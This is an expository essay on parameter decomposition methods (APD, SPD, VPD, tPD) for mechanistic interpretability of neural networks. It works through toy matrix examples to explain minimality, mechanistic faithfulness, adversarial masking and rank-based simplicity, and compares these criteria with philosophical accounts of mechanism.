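Inputs of the form $(0,x)$ behave like the first row, and inputs along $(1,-1)$ like the second. As with the two splits of $W$, only minimality can separate these. (Keeping the matrix whole would take one component on every input, but a component of rank two, which counts against it under simplicity.)

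### APD: rank the components and keep the top few

Braun and colleagues estimate use from gradients. They run the target network on an input $x$ and compute how fast each output number $f_o$ would change with each weight $\theta_i$. The attribution of component $P_c$ is then

$$a_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of outputs. The inner sum multiplies each weight's rate by the component's entry for that weight. It gives the change in output $o$ from removing the component, on the assumption that the rate stays constant all the way. The rest is a root-mean-square average over the outputs, which stops rises and falls from cancelling.

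The copying layer is linear, so the assumption holds here and the inner sum exactly equals the piece's contribution. On $(3,0)$, $S_1$ has an attribution of $\sqrt{(3^2+0^2)/2}\approx 2.1$ and $S_2$ has zero, while $T_1$ and $T_2$ each have 1.5.

APD keeps the $k$ components with the highest attributions, adds them into a new parameter vector $\kappa(x)$, and runs the network a second time with $\kappa(x)$ as its weights:

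$$\kappa(x)=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }k}P_c,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}=D\big(f(x\mid\theta^*),\,f(x\mid\kappa(x))\big).$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, for instance by their mean squared difference. The researcher sets the number of components by choosing $k$, so this loss, despite its name, doesn't count them. It measures how badly the network does with that many. With $k=1$ and the input $(3,0)$, the straight split has zero loss. The tilted split has to drop one of two equally ranked pieces, so it outputs $(1.5,1.5)$ or $(1.5,-1.5)$, for a loss of 2.25. Training adjusts the entries of the components to reduce these losses. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained some of the activations inside the network to match, because the kept components might otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

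APD's weak point is that someone has to choose $k$, and nobody knows the right value for a network whose mechanisms haven't been found yet. If $k$ is 2 in the example, APD keeps every component, so both splits score zero on every input and nothing favours either. If $k$ is 1 and the data include an input like $(3,2)$, which uses both numbers, training will push a single component to handle both.

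Braun and colleagues partly addressed the problem by fixing the total number of active components across a batch of inputs, instead of the number for each input. In a toy model with 100 input features, each present in 1% of inputs, an input has one feature on average. They allowed an average of 1.28 active components per input so that a batch would almost never have more features than active components. But most batches then had more active components than they needed, and the computation for one feature spread across several components.

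A bad $k$ can also change which mechanisms APD finds. The toy model just mentioned has a layer of 50 neurons, with one matrix leading in and another leading out. APD split the outgoing matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per feature. SPD later split it into 50 subcomponents that seem to act together whatever the input, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded in the SPD paper that the matrix is a single component of rank 50. They attribute the earlier result to a poorly chosen $k$.

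Gradient estimates can also be wrong, because the rate of change at the current weights may not predict the effect of removing a component. Attention layers use a function called softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to one. With scores of 10 and 0, the first share is about 0.99995. This share barely changes when the scores change slightly, so the gradient estimate is that removing the 10 would lower it by about 0.0005. Actually removing it would make the scores equal and lower the share to one half. An error like this makes APD keep the wrong components and then train them to perform computations that belong to other components. Only the kept components receive a training signal from the second run, which makes the mistake harder to undo.

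### SPD: predict how far each piece must stay

SPD drops both the ranking and the gradient estimate. It assigns each subcomponent $c$ a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on each input. At 0, one may weaken the subcomponent by any amount or remove it. At 1, it must stay at full strength. A value of 0.95 means that it can lose up to five per cent without much effect on the output. Measuring these values directly would be intractable, so a small trained function predicts them:

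$$h_c(x)=V_c\cdot z(x),\qquad g_c(x)=\sigma_H\big(\gamma_c(h_c(x))\big).$$

Here $z(x)$ is the vector of activations arriving at the matrix, and $h_c$ is how much of it lies along the direction $V_c$ that the subcomponent reads. Each subcomponent has its own tiny neural network $\gamma_c$, which turns $h_c$ into a score, and $\sigma_H$ clips the score to the range from 0 to 1. For $S_1$, $h_c$ is the first number, so $\gamma$ only has to learn that $S_1$ is needed exactly when that number is nonzero.

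To test the predictions, training scales every subcomponent by a random factor between its $g$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. That pressure alone would be satisfied by predicting 1 for everything. SPD therefore adds a penalty on the predictions themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{c}|g^l_c(x)|^p,\qquad p>0.$$

The penalty is the sum of every causal importance raised to the power $p$, taken over all subcomponents of all the matrices $l$. When every causal importance is 0 or 1, this sum is the number of subcomponents the input needs. On $(3,0)$, the penalty is 1 for the straight split. For the tilted split, scaling $T_1$ by $m_1$ and $T_2$ by $m_2$ gives the output $(1.5(m_1+m_2),\,1.5(m_1-m_2))$. This equals $(3,0)$ only if both factors are 1, so both pieces have causal importance 1 and the penalty is 2.

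Splitting a needed component into smaller ones doesn't lower the penalty, because causal importance depends on whether a component must be kept, not on its size. Suppose $S_1$ is split into two halves, each with 0.5 in the top-left corner. On the input $(3,0)$, removing either half leaves $(1.5,0)$, so both must stay at full strength. Both therefore have $g=1$, and the penalty doubles from 1 to 2. In sparse dictionary learning, splitting can lower the penalty when $p$ is above 1, because the penalty depends on how strongly each unit is active. With $p=2$, replacing one unit at strength 1 with two at strength one half lowers the penalty from 1 to $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$.

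SPD still requires choosing how heavily to weight the penalty against errors in the output. If the weight is too low, several subcomponents in the toy model respond to the same feature, and if it is too high, causal importances that should be 1 fall well below 1 and the outputs are wrong. But Bushnaq and colleagues found that the exact value of this weight matters much less than that of $k$. In an idealised case with no noise, where unused mechanisms have no effect at all, any weight above zero would work.

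A single reading isn't always enough to predict whether a subcomponent matters. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* gives the example of a text that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager. The two occurrences of "bank" may produce the same reading, though the second is likely to matter more for what follows "manager". The paper therefore gives the predicting function information about the other words in the text and their positions. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) point out that a subcomponent may also respond strongly to an input even though later parts of the network suppress its effect, which is common with superposition. Its causal importance should then be low.

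For the language model decomposed with VPD, the penalty is the same sum, averaged over every position in every text. Bushnaq and colleagues found that an average position uses 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents that are ever appreciably important, or about 2 per cent. Running the model with only the subcomponents whose causal importance is above zero raises its prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. The subcomponents counted as needed are therefore a trained estimate of which ones are required for most of the output.

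### The inputs settle where the cuts go

If a fraction $q$ of the copying layer's inputs lie along the axes and the rest lie along the diagonals, the straight split needs $2-q$ pieces on average and the tilted split needs $1+q$. When 60 per cent of the inputs lie along the axes, the straight split needs 1.4 pieces and the tilted split needs 1.6. At 40 per cent, the straight split needs 1.6 and the tilted split needs 1.4, even though the layer's weights are the same.

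Keeping all four pieces at half size does not solve the problem, because the input $(3,0)$ would then need three of them. If the inputs point in all directions, nearly every input needs both pieces of any split, so minimality cannot favour one split over another. The SPD paper includes a toy model with this property. The model squeezes five input features into a plane, 72 degrees apart, and passes them through a 2×2 identity matrix. Each of the two pieces can be idle on at most one of the five features, so at least three features need both pieces in any split. SPD returned two pieces that add up to the identity. In such cases the individual pieces have no significance, and the whole matrix is the better candidate for a component. In a discussion of the VPD paper on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq and colleagues conceded more generally that the method would have trouble separating circuits in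 the same layer that are all active on every word of every text, or that are always active together.

The components an input uses also depend on the rest of the network. If a ReLU follows the copying layer, the input $(3,-3)$ needs only $S_1$, because the second output is zero with or without $S_2$.

The criterion therefore identifies the mechanisms of a set of weights only relative to a distribution of inputs. Braun and colleagues build this into their definition, which selects the components that give the shortest description of the network's behaviour per data point over the training dataset. Two researchers could correctly apply the criterion to the same weights and report different mechanisms because they used different collections of text.

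### Normal conditions in physiology

Physiologists also take some conditions for granted. When they explain how the heart pumps, they assume a living body at about 37 degrees, with blood of the usual composition. A donor heart on ice doesn't beat, but nobody counts this against the explanation. If "mechanism" in biology tacitly means "mechanism under normal conditions", then the explicit conditions in parameter decomposition are hardly an objection to it.

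Training data are also a principled choice of normal conditions. Gradient descent shaped the weights using only those inputs, much as a heart developed in a body at a certain temperature and descends from hearts that worked in such bodies. The analogy weakens when developers train the network further on other data or users send it text unlike its training data, and someone then has to decide which inputs count as normal.

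But normal conditions determine less in physiology than they do here. They determine whether the heart works, and perhaps which of its parts matter for a given phenomenon, but an anatomist can see where the valve ends and the chamber begins even in a heart on ice. In the copying layer, the inputs determine the boundaries between components. Their frequency matters too, because minimality is an average. A shift from 60 to 40 per cent axis inputs replaces $S_1$ and $S_2$ with $T_1$ and $T_2$, whereas sprinting every day doesn't change which parts a heart has. A defender could reply that a linear copying layer has no natural boundaries to find, and that a network with nonlinearities and thousands of dimensions will usually have one split that scores far better than any other under any reasonable mixture of texts. That may well be true, but it is a claim about trained networks, and the criterion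 doesn't guarantee it.

### When the inputs are few

The dependence is at its worst when the data are narrow. Suppose the copying layer only ever receives inputs $(x,0)$. Then this split is as good as the straight one:

$$I=\begin{pmatrix}1&7\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-7\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both pieces have rank one, and on $(x,0)$ the first alone produces the output. The 7 could be any number, because the data only ever multiplies it by zero. Removing the first piece and feeding in $(0,1)$ gives $(-7,1)$ instead of $(0,1)$.

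Vigouroux and Sharkey found this in practice. When they ran parameter decomposition on a single feature of the five-feature toy model, the weights that read the other four features took arbitrary values. They also decomposed a 12-block language model on just two prompts, the openings of two common lines of Python code. The pieces reproduced the model's completions of both, but removing any of them badly disturbed the model on other text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, which applied SPD to two sentences about athletes in GPT-2 small, describes a related risk. Most of the model is idle on two sentences, and training can write new computation into the idle components, perhaps a smaller circuit than the one the model uses. To prevent this, the paper swaps in the decomposed weights for only a random selection of layers at a time, so that the new pieces have to work alongside the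 original weights.

To address this, tPD adds a second stream of inputs, drawn from the model's ordinary training data. The catch-all component is always fully present on this stream, so the subcomponents needn't explain the ordinary text, but they still incur the importance penalty if the model needs them there. In the example, let inputs $(0,x)$ form the second stream. The piece with the 7 interferes with them, so it must stay for the rest to cancel it, and it incurs the penalty. If the 7 were a 0, the piece could be removed and would avoid the penalty. The second stream therefore determines the entries that the first does not.

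The parts still depend on the chosen inputs. With one feature as the target, tPD found only the slice of the toy model's identity matrix that copies that feature, but with three features it found the whole matrix. Narrow data can also merge parts that broader data would separate. If $(3,3)$ is the only target input, $S_1$ and $S_2$ always act together in the same proportion, so the single piece $T_1$ can replace both. Vigouroux and Sharkey think this happened on a smaller language model, where tPD needed only 77 subcomponents for two prompts that activate at least 1,708 in the full decomposition.

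They advise choosing target data that splits the components at the desired granularity. This brings tPD closer to the new mechanists' order of discovery, in which investigators identify the phenomenon before its parts. It also requires the investigator to know beforehand roughly how finely the network should be split.

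## Why must unused components be removable in every combination?

Suppose three components contribute to a network's output on some input. The first adds 2, the second adds 3 and the third subtracts 3, so the output is 2. Removing the second and third together leaves it at 2, but removing only the third raises it to 5, and removing only the second lowers it to −1. Only the first component is needed on this input if unused components just have to be removable all at once, but all three are needed if unused components have to be removable in every combination.

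Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) adopt the stricter rule and list it as a requirement of its own, mechanistic faithfulness: on any input, every subset of components that includes the needed ones must be enough to produce the output. The rule also covers components kept at part strength. Halving the second component in the example gives 0.5 instead of 2, which reveals the cancellation just as well. (Redundant components are the reverse case, since one can remove either of them but not both.)

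### The condition in the APD paper

The requirement is older than its name. Braun and colleagues had already written it into the definition behind APD. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if component $P_c$ is active on input $x$ and 0 if it is inactive. Now let the strength $\gamma_c(x,t)$ of each component move steadily from 1, at $t=0$, to $s_c(x)$, at $t=1$, without ever turning back. The condition is that

$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_{c}\gamma_c(x,t)\,P_c\Big)\approx f(x\mid\theta^*)$$

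for every $t$ and every such set of curves. An active component stays at 1 throughout. An inactive one falls to 0, and it may fall early, late or in stages. One can therefore pass through any combination of partial strengths on the way, so the condition covers all of them. With $n$ inactive components, the output must stay the same throughout an $n$-dimensional cube. Removing all the inactive components at once tests only one corner of that cube.

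Braun and colleagues wanted this condition to exclude cancelling components, such as the unrelated expert networks and the remainder that balances them. APD relies on its gradient estimates rather than checking the condition directly. In the opening example, the three attributions are 2, 3 and 3. With $k=1$, APD would keep one of the cancelling components and output 3 or −3, and training would penalise the error. This protection depends on how accurate the gradient estimates are, and APD's second run tests only one combination of removals.

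### A decomposition that memorises the data

If unused components don't have to be removable in every combination, a decomposition can be a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with an invented component for each training input and a leftover that restores the total. Each invented component has causal importance 1 on its own input and 0 on every other, and the leftover never counts as needed. The table therefore needs only one component on each training input, but it has no entry for a new input.

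The copying layer from the previous section is small enough to show why minimality alone cannot exclude such a table. Let its training inputs be $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(3,3)$. The pieces $S_1$, $S_2$ and $T_1$ each reproduce one of them, so they can serve as the three entries. Since $S_1$ and $S_2$ already add up to the identity, the leftover has to be $-T_1$:

$$I = S_1+S_2+T_1+(-T_1).$$

| Input | Pieces needed, straight split | Pieces needed, lookup table, if the rest need only be removable all at once | Pieces needed, lookup table, if the rest must be removable in any combination |
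|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $(0,3)$ | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $(3,3)$ | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Under the weaker rule, the lookup table beats the straight split, because it has a ready-made answer for $(3,3)$. Minimality would therefore favour memorising. The stricter rule reverses the order. On $(3,0)$, $T_1$ gives $(1.5,1.5)$ and the leftover gives $(-1.5,-1.5)$, so removing either one alone changes the output and both count as needed. (VPD fixes the importance of its remainder component at zero, so there the table would cause errors in the output instead of a higher count.)

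The problem in the table is that $T_1$, which exists only to answer $(3,3)$, interferes with the other two inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness rules out such interference, which makes it harder to replace one general component with many specialised ones.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

The stricter rule also lets researchers put separate explanations together. Suppose the components in a set $K_1$ explain the network's output on $x_1$, and those in $K_2$ explain its output on $x_2$. If the decomposition is mechanistically faithful, the two sets together still give the right output on both inputs:

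$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{c\in K_1\cup K_2}P_c\Big)\approx f(x_1\mid\theta^*),\qquad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\sum_{c\in K_1\cup K_2}P_c\Big)\approx f(x_2\mid\theta^*).$$

This follows from the definition, because the union contains everything that each input needs. The lookup table fails here. It explains $(3,0)$ by $S_1$ and $(3,3)$ by $T_1$, and each explanation gives the right output on its own input. But $S_1$ and $T_1$ together turn $(3,0)$ into $(4.5,1.5)$ and $(3,3)$ into $(6,3)$, and both outputs are wrong.

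Bushnaq and colleagues hope to work upwards in this way, from single inputs to narrow tasks such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole network. Mechanistic faithfulness would make explanations of a thousand sentences add up to an account of one system. Otherwise they might be only a list, which is much further from what a biologist expects of a mechanism. Some earlier mechanists in philosophy also required that each part of a mechanism can be altered separately. Mechanistic faithfulness requires something similar of the parts that an input doesn't use, but it doesn't specify how the parts in use depend on one another.

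### Random masks and worst-case masks

Both SPD and VPD test the requirement by multiplying each subcomponent by a number called a mask,

$$m_c = g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1,$$

where $g_c$ is its predicted causal importance. The mask therefore lies between $g_c$ and 1. If $g_c$ is 0.4 and $r_c$ is 0.5, for example, it is 0.7. The output should stay the same for every choice of the $r_c$, a condition that Bushnaq and colleagues state in the SPD paper.

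SPD draws each $r_c$ at random, and one draw per training step was enough for toy models. In the opening example, suppose the two cancelling components both have a predicted importance of 0. The output is then $2+3m_2-3m_3$. Random masks give an average squared error of 1.5, which training would penalize, whereas always removing both components together gives no error. The worst masks, which keep one component and delete the other, give a squared error of 9.

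With thousands of subcomponents, the gap between the average error and the worst error can be much larger, because random draws almost never include the worst combinations. If the average error were exactly zero, the worst error would be zero too, but in practice some error always remains. When Bushnaq and colleagues moved from toy models to language models, they found they had underestimated this problem.

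VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimisation routine that searches for the most damaging masks. It computes how the error changes with each $r_c$, moves them all in the direction that increases the error, clips them to the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. During training, the adversary takes only three steps per batch of text, but it starts from the values it reached on the previous batch. VPD also keeps the random masks, partly because they prevent training from stalling early on. Adding the adversary to an otherwise identical run improved the decomposition's predictions most when the $r_c$ were small, which is when the masks remove most of the supposedly unneeded weights.

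One of the paper's case studies shows that the easier tests can mislead. After "The princess lost", the language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her", first without an adversary and then with one.

| Test | Six subcomponents, chosen without an adversary | 150 subcomponents, chosen with an adversary |
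|---|---|---|
| Keep only the chosen subcomponents | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Scale the others at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Let the adversary scale the others | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents pass the random test easily, so random masks aren't enough. A set of 14 chosen using random masks also fell below 0.0005 against the adversary. The six do raise the probability of "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. The full model's 0.586 results from that competition, most of which an account of the six leaves out. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the existing work on finding circuits has the same defect, because it removes everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. The drop to 0.443 for the set of 150 shows that even this set is incomplete.

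### How robust is the decomposition?

To evaluate the finished decomposition of the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues ran an adversary from scratch for more steps than in training. They measured the damage as the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Adversary's steps | Divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
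| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among the 50,277 words and word fragments in the vocabulary would diverge by at most 10.8. After 160 steps the masked model is therefore far worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary can weaken only what VPD has marked as wholly or partly unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition somewhat robust to about 20 steps but clearly not robust to 160. At about 20 steps, the model's text is still not entirely nonsensical.

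Milder tests also suggest that the "unneeded" subcomponents affect the model's predictions. Weakening them at random raises the prediction error from 2.72 to 2.84, and removing them all raises it to 2.94. If they had no effect, all three figures would be the same.

### Why perfect robustness would be too strict

A network that computes in superposition could not pass a perfect test even if its decomposition were correct. Suppose 100 circuits are inactive on some input, but each still adds noise of size 0.01 and random sign to a shared neuron. The noise mostly cancels, typically totaling about $\sqrt{100}\times 0.01=0.1$, which does no harm if the neuron responds only to inputs above 0.3. Random masks reduce the typical total to about 0.06. But an adversary can delete the circuits with negative noise and keep the 50 or so with positive noise, which gives $50\times 0.01=0.5$ and makes the neuron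 respond.

With $n$ circuits, the adversary can make the noise about $\sqrt n/2$ times its usual size, which is 5 times for 100 circuits and 50 times for 10,000. Perfect robustness would therefore require counting many inactive circuits as needed on every input, and minimality would serve no purpose. Braun and colleagues had expected networks of this kind to satisfy their condition up to an error about the size of the existing noise, but in this example that holds only for typical combinations, not the worst ones.

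To solve this, Bushnaq and colleagues propose making the adversary use the same $r_c$ on every input in a batch. On a second input, the noise from the 100 circuits has different signs, so the 50 circuits that all pushed upwards on the first input now add up to only about $\sqrt{50}\times0.01\approx0.07$. A mask that fits the noise on one input is therefore harmless on nearly all others. A shared mask still exposes the fault in the lookup table, because keeping $T_1$ and deleting the leftover spoils the output on all three inputs at once.

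The adversary that produced the figures in the table had to share its masks across 128 texts of 512 positions each. Noise that varies independently from one position to the next should largely average out over some 65,000 positions, so the collapse at 160 steps probably reflects real faults in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that they expect much better is possible.

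Part of the failure may come from testing pieces that are too small. VPD masks rank-one subcomponents separately and groups them into components only afterwards. If the +3 and −3 of the opening example belonged to one component, the adversary would have to scale them together, and their joint contribution would always be zero. Grouping pieces can therefore turn a failure into a pass, but never a pass into a failure, because pieces that are removable in every combination are also removable as a group. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

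### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no fully satisfying answer. They suggest considering which ablations people might realistically want to perform, and on which data. For example, someone might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology. Nobody would choose this set to fit the noise on a sentence about cooking. If it happened to fit, the edited model would go wrong on that sentence and behave normally elsewhere. On this view, a decomposition is robust enough if the ablations people actually perform are unlikely to be damaging.

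They accept that the inactive circuits therefore "really are *somewhat* involved" in computing the output. An account that leaves these circuits out is still mostly faithful, and they think the brevity is usually worth the lost faithfulness. They also suggest replacing the nearly all-or-nothing importance values with a sliding scale, so that one decomposition could give either a short, rough account of an input or a long, accurate one.

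This weakens the claim that components are objective features of the network. Whether a decomposition survives a given set of ablations on given data does not depend on anyone's purposes, but the requirement no longer specifies which ablations to use. Two researchers who plan different edits could therefore count different components as needed on the same input without either being mistaken. The components already depended on the distribution of inputs, and now they also depend on the intended use. Even a fixed standard might not single out one decomposition, since Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a whole space of equally good and mechanistically faithful decompositions exists.

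An account of how the heart pumps includes the valves, however strict its standard for what matters. If parameter components also stayed the same across a wide range of reasonable standards, that would be good evidence that they are objective. Researchers could test this by decomposing one network at several levels of robustness and comparing the results.

We want to know a network's mechanisms partly to predict the effects of changes that nobody has planned yet. A decomposition that is safe only for planned ablations gives little help with this, which is another drawback of tying the standard to them.

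Combining explanations requires being able to add the components that other inputs use to those that one input uses, which suggests a less arbitrary standard. These combinations depend on the network and its data, not on what anyone intends to edit. The lookup table would fail this test, as the union of $S_1$ and $T_1$ showed. The 100 noisy circuits would probably pass, because other inputs would switch them on for reasons unrelated to the sign of their noise on this input. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest directing the adversary towards such combinations, but to improve its search, not to define how much robustness is enough.

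## What makes a component simple, and does simplicity belong to a mechanism?

A decomposition could have only one component, the target network's own parameter vector. It would sum to the original weights, use one component on every input, and have no unused components. It would therefore meet every requirement discussed so far without splitting the network into parts. Only simplicity, the preference for components that have low rank and span few matrices, would rule it out.

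### What it costs to describe one input

Braun and colleagues derive both simplicity and minimality from the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of some data is the shortest. Imagine two people who both have a list of a network's $C$ components. One of them runs the network on an input and tells the other which components mattered and how much. Suppose for now that every component is a rank-one piece of a single matrix, and that $\alpha$ bits are enough to state one attribution.

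Listing all the attributions takes $\alpha C$ bits. If most of them are zero, listing only the nonzero ones takes fewer bits, but the list must also identify which components are active. Identifying one component out of $C$ takes $\log_2 C$ yes-or-no answers, so each active component takes $\log_2 C+\alpha$ bits. With $C=1{,}024$ and $\alpha=5$, the full list takes 5,120 bits, and a list of three active components takes $3\times(10+5)=45$. The short list takes fewer bits until about 341 components are active.

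Some components need a higher rank, such as one that operates on the days of the week arranged in a circle. Braun and colleagues treat a component of rank two as a pair of rank-one pieces that always act together. Described separately, the pair costs $2\log_2 C+2\alpha$, or 30 bits. Described as one component, it needs only one name but still two strengths, which makes $\log_2 C+2\alpha$, or 20 bits. The same reasoning applies to any rank and to components that span several matrices. Writing $s_c(x)$ for 1 if component $P_c$ is active on input $x$ and 0 if it is not, the total is

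$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c(x)\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of the component that lies in matrix $l$. Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\log_2 C\underbrace{\sum_c s_c(x)}_{\text{minimality}}+\;\alpha\underbrace{\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_l\operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})}_{\text{simplicity}}.$$

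Minimality is the number of active components, and simplicity is their total rank.

The weakest step in this derivation is adding $\alpha$ bits for each unit of rank. APD computes one attribution for a component, whatever its rank, so $\alpha$ bits would be enough to report it. Each active component would then take $\log_2 C+\alpha$ bits, and merging all the components into one would always give the shortest message. Only the extra bits for rank prevent this, and the receiver has no obvious use for them.

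### A smooth stand-in for rank

Gradient descent cannot minimise rank directly, because rank is a whole number and a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same. It is also too sensitive to noise. As Filan remarked to Sharkey, a little noise gives every matrix full rank. APD therefore uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Braun and colleagues replace this count with a sum of powers,

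$$\sum_m|\lambda_m|^p,\qquad 0<p<1,$$

where $\lambda_m$ are the singular values. This is the $p$-th power of a quantity called the Schatten norm.

With $p=\tfrac12$, each singular value counts as its square root. The copying layer's identity matrix has singular values 1 and 1 and scores 2, while the piece $S_1$, which copies only the first number, scores 1. If noise gives $S_1$ a second singular value of 0.01, its rank jumps to 2 but its score rises only to 1.1. Reducing a singular value of 0.01 also lowers the penalty ten times as fast as reducing one of 1, so training tends to push small values to zero.

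The score is still not the rank, because it depends on the magnitude of the matrix's entries. Multiplying $S_1$ by four raises its score to 2, the same as the identity's, though its rank is still one. Sharkey told Filan that he and his colleagues were not fully happy with this notion of simplicity, but thought it fairly reasonable.

SPD and VPD avoid the Schatten norm by building every subcomponent with rank one from the start. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, local loss landscape decomposition, which also searches parameter space, allows pieces of higher rank.

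### When two pieces count as one

The formula implies a rule for merging components. In the copying layer, suppose both numbers are nonzero on a share $p$ of the inputs, and exactly one of them is nonzero on a share $q$. (This $p$ has nothing to do with the exponent above.) With $S_1$ and $S_2$ as separate components, the average cost is

$$p\,(2\log_2 C+2\alpha)+q\,(\log_2 C+\alpha).$$

If they form one component of rank two, any input that needs either piece incurs the cost of both, and the average is

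$$(p+q)(\log_2 C+2\alpha).$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $p\log_2 C-\alpha q$. Merging therefore gives the shorter description when

$$\alpha q<p\log_2 C.$$

Merging two pieces into one component saves the $\log_2 C$ bits needed to name a second component whenever both pieces are active, but adds $\alpha$ bits whenever only one is. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which both are active and $q$ the share on which only one is. With $C=1{,}024$ and $\alpha=5$, merging saves 10 bits or adds 5, so it shortens the description on average if $q<2p$. The layer therefore has one mechanism if $p$ is 30 per cent and $q$ is 40 per cent, but two if $p$ is 10 per cent and $q$ is 60 per cent.

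Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) use almost the same formula to group VPD's subcomponents into components, and they express the rule through how often two pieces act together. For two pieces that the network uses equally often, let $r$ be the chance that one is needed when the other is. Merging then pays if

$$\alpha<\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\log_2 C}{2}.$$

With 1,024 components, this gives the following thresholds.

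| $\alpha$ | Merge two pieces if, when one is needed, the other is needed more than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% of the time |
| 5 | 50% of the time |
| 50 | 91% of the time |
| 500 | 99% of the time |

At $\alpha=0$ rank is not penalised, so all components merge and the method returns the whole target network. Braun and colleagues note that as $\alpha$ grows without limit, all components end up with rank one, although strictly, two pieces that never act apart have $q=0$ and merge at any finite $\alpha$. The researcher who sets $\alpha$ therefore decides how coarse the network's mechanisms are. Reading $\alpha$ literally, as the precision of an attribution, does not narrow the choice much, since five bits put the threshold at 50 per cent and 32 bits put it at 86 per cent.

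Filan had expected the minimum description length principle to settle such choices, just as statisticians can use it to choose what degree of polynomial to fit to data. Sharkey replied that when some of the quantities are continuous, researchers have to fix them before minimising the rest. He doubted that there would be one optimal decomposition, and hoped at best for a frontier of good trade-offs. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully for the language model, since most subcomponents were already fairly interpretable on their own.

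No value of $\alpha$ separates pieces that are always active together. Filan gave the example of a car's steering wheel and speedometer, which both work whenever someone is driving. Their combined complexity is the same whether they are listed together or separately, but listing them together takes one name instead of two. Sharkey answered that whether to separate them depends on the function one wants to understand. If the function is getting a person from A to B and the driver ignores the speed, removing the speedometer doesn't affect the journey. They agreed that telling mechanisms apart requires inputs that activate one without the other, such as a mechanic's test of the speedometer alone.

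### What rank leaves out

Rank is also a poor measure of how much machinery a component contains. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running sum that later layers can read. One neuron can compute $\sigma(x_1)$ and write the result to an unused position in that sum. The matrices leading into and out of the neuron each contribute a rank of 1, so the total rank is 2. If two neurons in the same layer each compute half the result, the total rank is still 2, because both neurons read from the same direction and write to the same direction. But if the second neuron is in the next layer, the component uses four matrices and the total rank is 4. With $\alpha=5$, this adds 10 bits on every input that uses the component, although the network computes the same function.

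Braun and colleagues consider this bias towards single layers a flaw, because they want the parts of the learned algorithm, not of the architecture. They may have seen its effects in a network they built by hand to compute four wavy functions, each using ten neurons that were typically spread over several layers. Even in a result they picked from many runs, some of the outgoing weights were in the wrong component. They suspect either that the hand-built network is hard to train on or that the penalty discourages a component from having only a few weights in a layer. They speculatively suggest replacing rank with a version of the local learning coefficient, which measures roughly how tightly the network's performance constrains its weights.

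A new mechanist might be less troubled by this, because two neurons that each do half the computation at successive stages are organised differently from two that work in parallel, even if the result is the same. Machamer and colleagues want a description of a mechanism to include its stages, so on their account the layers are part of the description.

Rank can also miss most of a computation. Suppose a component reads one number $t=v\cdot x$, passes it to $n$ neurons with different thresholds $b_i$, and adds up their outputs along one direction $y$:

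$$y\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\sigma(u_i t-b_i).$$

The matrix into the neurons is $uv^\top$ and the matrix out of them is $yw^\top$, so the total rank is 2 for any number of neurons $n$. With one neuron, the component computes a line with a single bend, but with a thousand it can compute almost any curve with up to a thousand bends. APD treats the thresholds as a separate component that is always active, so they don't increase the measured complexity either.

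Rank can also make a simple operation look complex. Copying a thousand numbers unchanged takes a matrix of rank 1,000, though "copy everything" is a very short instruction. Filan noticed that, by rank, this matrix is as complex as one that rotates and stretches a thousand dimensions arbitrarily. He found this plausible, since there may be no good reason to compare neurons in one layer with neurons in another. He was less sure about adding the ranks of two components in the same layer, as if they shared no structure. Sharkey accepted this drawback because the aim is to divide the network into objects that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

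Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) want a short description of the computation, meaning the nonlinear steps that lead from input to output. In practice they minimise the description length of the weights that an input uses, which they call merely a proxy. They concede that the field lacks a principled, general measure of how computationally simple a subcomponent is, and that the proxies may fail in ways nobody has found yet.

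### Several circuits in one rank-one piece

One more failure of rank is already known: a subcomponent of rank one can contain more than one mechanism. Take a layer that adds its two inputs and writes the sum to the first output:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

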